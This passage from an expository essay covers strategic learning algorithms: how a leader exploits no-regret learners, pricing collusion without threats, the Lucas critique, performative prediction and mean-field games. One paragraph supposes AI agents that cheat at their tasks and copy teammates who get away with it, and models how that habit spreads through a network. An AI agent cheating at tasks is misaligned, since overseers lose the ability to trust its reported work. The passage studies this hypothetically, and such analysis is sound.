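| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Down while the learner plays Right. But a learner who expects Down will choose Middle, which is bad for the leader. If the leader commits to fixed probabilities of Up and Down, and the learner responds as well as possible, the leader can't average more than 0.

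Suppose they play 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action with the best total so far. The leader plays Up for the first 500 rounds. The learner's totals are then 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right, so the learner is playing Left. The leader switches to Down. After 50 more rounds the total for Left has dropped to 0, and the learner moves to Right. Middle is the best reply to Down, but its total is still −450 and does not reach 0 until the last round. The leader therefore earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

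The learner's total payoff is 0, the most any single action would have earned, so the learner has no regret. The same strategy works against exponential weights, the randomized no-regret algorithm, although that algorithm changes its choices more gradually. The strategy works because these algorithms score each action on its whole history, which the leader has filled with misleading rounds.

An algorithm with no swap regret resists the trick, because it also compares what it earned in the rounds where it played Right with what another action would have earned in those rounds. Middle would have earned 450 more. Hartline proves that, in games where the payoffs are known, a leader's advantage over such an algorithm is at most a constant times its remaining swap regret, but the constant can be large. Suppose the learner loses only 0.01 by doing what the leader wants, and the leader gains 1. A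 swap regret of 0.005 per round then lets the leader gain up to 0.5 per round. So two algorithms that both meet the no-regret standard can earn very different payoffs once someone looks for the difference between them.

### High prices without threats

Sometimes both sellers gain and customers pay more. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) consider a seller that uses a no-regret algorithm and a second seller that then chooses its own pricing policy. They prove that prices end up far above the competitive level without either seller having to threaten the other, even if the second seller does no better than it would by charging random prices.

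Suppose an item costs nothing to make, and customers buy from the cheaper seller at any price up to 10. If the sellers undercut each other, the price falls to almost nothing. But suppose the second seller picks a random price between 0 and 10 each round. The learner's best price is then 5, which wins half the sales and earns 2.50 per round on average. The second seller wins the other half at an average price of 2.50, so it earns 1.25 per round. The average customer pays 3.75.

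The second seller can do better by choosing its random prices more carefully. Let the probability that its price is at least p be 3.68/p for every p from 3.68 to 10, so that it charges 10 about 37 per cent of the time. A learner that charges any price p in this range then earns p × 3.68/p = 3.68 on average. A slight adjustment to the probabilities makes the learner's best price just under 10. The second seller undercuts that price 63 per cent of the time and also earns about 3.68. Customers now pay 7.36 on average, nearly three quarters of the monopoly price.

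The second seller's prices never depend on what the learner does, so there is no punishment for a regulator to find. A stricter learning standard would not help customers either, because an algorithm with no swap regret would respond to these random prices in the same way. The result does depend on the second seller keeping to its policy, and the high prices could disappear if it switched to an ordinary learning algorithm of the kind that converges to the competitive price.

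### When the components respond to the model

Strategic agents may also change their behaviour because of what an outsider has learned about them. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another. The best-known example is the link between inflation and employment. Suppose employment rises above its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expect. If they have long expected 2 per cent, the data will show higher employment in years of 4 per cent inflation than in years of 2 per cent. A government that treats this as a fixed relationship may aim for 4 per cent every year. Once people expect 4 per cent, the extra employment disappears.

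The same problem, known as the Lucas critique, applies to a coupling measured in a market. Suppose a regulator estimates how strongly trading programs follow one another and concludes that halting trade after a 7 per cent fall would stop a crash from spreading. If firms then reprogram their software to sell before the halt begins, the programs will follow one another more closely as prices approach the limit. The regulator's prediction could then fail even if its estimate of the old coupling was correct. To predict the effect of the halt, it needs to know why the programs followed one another, which is the kind of detail a minimal model leaves out. The remedy is to model what stays the same when the policy changes, such as people's goals and the information they have.

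Predictions can have this effect even when policy stays the same. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed this in *Performative Prediction*. Suppose an app predicts how many minutes a road will take, and some drivers avoid the road if the prediction is high. If the app predicts θ, the actual time is

T(θ) = 30 − 0.5θ

A prediction of 20 minutes comes true. If the app starts at 22 and uses each result as its next prediction, it predicts 19, then 20.5, then 19.75, and settles at 20. If drivers react more strongly, so that T(θ) = 50 − 1.5θ, a prediction of 20 still comes true. But starting from 22, the app predicts 17, then 24.5, then 13.25, and the errors keep growing.

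As in renormalization, each repetition of a step multiplies a small difference by a fixed factor, here −0.5 or −1.5. The app's starting point is irrelevant if the factor is smaller than 1 in size, and relevant if it is larger. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove a general version for predictions that are repeatedly refitted to new data. If people react weakly enough to a prediction, the updates converge to one that stays accurate after people react to it. So a model that affects what it predicts can still be reliable, but someone has to measure how strong the effect is.

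Agents can also change one another by imitation. Suppose a firm tests its agents one at a time and finds that they rarely cheat at their tasks, but an agent that sees a teammate get away with cheating tends to copy it. This would be a serious problem for predicting a group's behaviour from measurements of single agents. That approach worked for language models choosing between two opinions because researchers measured how each model responds to others. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone omits that response, though a minimal model could still include it. If every agent exposed to a cheat has a 40 per cent chance of copying it, and each cheater exposes two new agents, each produces 0.8 new cheaters on average and the cheating tends to die out. If each cheater exposes three, the average is 1.2 and the cheating can spread through a large network. But if agents carry the habit over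 to new tasks, the copying rate may have to depend on what they have seen before as well as what their neighbours are doing now.

### When every agent is negligible

Strategic behaviour need not make every detail matter. If each agent has a tiny effect on the whole, it gains almost nothing by trying to influence the others and can treat their overall behaviour as given. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and independently Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, made this idea precise in the mid-2000s with the theory of mean-field games. In these games, each agent responds as well as it can to the distribution of everyone's behaviour, and a solution is a distribution that these responses reproduce. Under suitable conditions, if everyone in a group of N agents follows the solution, no agent can gain more than an amount of order 1/√N by deviating alone.

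A simple case shows what drops out. Suppose each seller wants to charge aᵢ + c m, where m is the average price, aᵢ depends on the seller's own situation and c is how strongly sellers follow the average. Averaging over all the sellers gives m = ā + c m, so

m = ā / (1 − c)

where ā is the average of the aᵢ. Nothing else about the sellers affects the average price. With 10,000 sellers and c = 0.5, a seller whose aᵢ rises by 1 raises the average price by only 0.0002. But with c = 0.99 the same change raises it by 0.01, fifty times as much. Whether an agent is negligible therefore depends on how closely agents follow one another as well as on how many there are. Near a critical point, a large population may not be large enough.

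The standard theorems also require that each agent's payoff depend on the others only through their overall distribution, and that a small change in that distribution change the payoff only slightly. The second condition rules out a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, because a single price cut can take everyone else's sales. The agents must be of one type, or of a few types in known proportions. The random influences on them must be independent, or the theory must treat any shared influence separately.

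Even then there may be several solutions, and small details can determine which one occurs. Lasry and Lions showed that the solution is unique if agents prefer, in a precise sense, to avoid what the others are doing. Drivers choosing roads fit this condition well, but traders who imitate one another do not. Such traders may end up mostly buying or mostly selling, just as strongly coupled spins may end up mostly up or mostly down.

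Simulations by Asker and colleagues offer some evidence that having more sellers helps keep prices competitive. Among programs that learn only from the prices they charge, the share of runs that ended above the competitive price was 100 per cent with two sellers, about 72 per cent with three, 20 per cent with four and 0.1 per cent with ten. But when customers saw the products as different and did not all buy the cheapest, the share was still about 61 per cent with six sellers. These are few sellers for a theory about huge populations, so the results do not settle what would happen with thousands.

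The number of sellers can also be misleading. If 10,000 shops use the same company's pricing program, that company can change all their prices with one update. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that online platforms increasingly supply pricing algorithms to the sellers they host. In a mean-field argument, such a platform counts as one very large participant.

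### Another class, or none?

When a strategic choice changes the macrobehaviour, the system may have moved to a different universality class in the broad sense, or it may not belong to any class. In the simulations by Asker and colleagues, the programs that exactly update their estimates for every price form a class, because they all reach a competitive price whatever their initial estimates. The programs that update only the estimate for the price they charged tend to end up above the competitive price, but have little else in common, and their final prices range from about 5 to 10. Changing the updating rule therefore moves a market out of the first class, but grouping the other programs into a second class would give almost no information about their prices.

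When firms can choose their programs, a class will last only if no firm has a reason to leave it. Carissimo and colleagues studied this choice as a game between two designers. Each designer picked how fast a Q-learning program learns, how often it experiments and how much it values the future, from 1,000 possible combinations. The two programs then competed for 40,000 rounds, and each designer received the profits of their own program. Of the million possible pairs, only one was stable, meaning that neither designer could gain by changing their program while the other's stayed the same. Both programs in that pair experimented in more than a quarter of rounds, and their prices were erratic and only slightly above the competitive level. The most profitable pairs were unstable, so Carissimo and colleagues argue that firms would have to coordinate their designs to keep prices very high.

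Wu and Zeevi reach a similar conclusion about sellers that estimate demand. Each seller earns more by taking its rivals' prices into account, so all of them should end up doing so and charging competitive prices. In both studies, strategic choice makes the outcome less sensitive to detail because it eliminates the designs that would have led to other outcomes.

Asker and colleagues found the opposite incentive. In their market, a firm never loses by choosing the program that learns only from its own prices. Both firms charge about 8 if they both choose it, and the price is 2.13 if either does not. Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies count profits. Asker and colleagues compare the prices at which the programs settle, while Carissimo and colleagues include what the programs earn as they learn. A firm that can train its program cheaply in a simulation is closer to Asker's case,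 though the simulation may not contain the rivals it will meet. A firm that has to learn from real customers is closer to Carissimo's. Carissimo and colleagues considered only Q-learning, so a design that is stable within that family could lose to a program of another kind.

Firms' choices may never settle. Suppose one trading rule profits from a second, the second from a third, and the third from the first, as in rock-paper-scissors. Firms will keep switching to whichever rule is currently profitable, and the market's behaviour will change with them. A study done while most firms used one rule could correctly identify which details were irrelevant at the time and be wrong a year later. If the switching follows a regular cycle, averages over the whole cycle may still be predictable, but to find them someone would have to observe the market for longer than firms keep the same programs.
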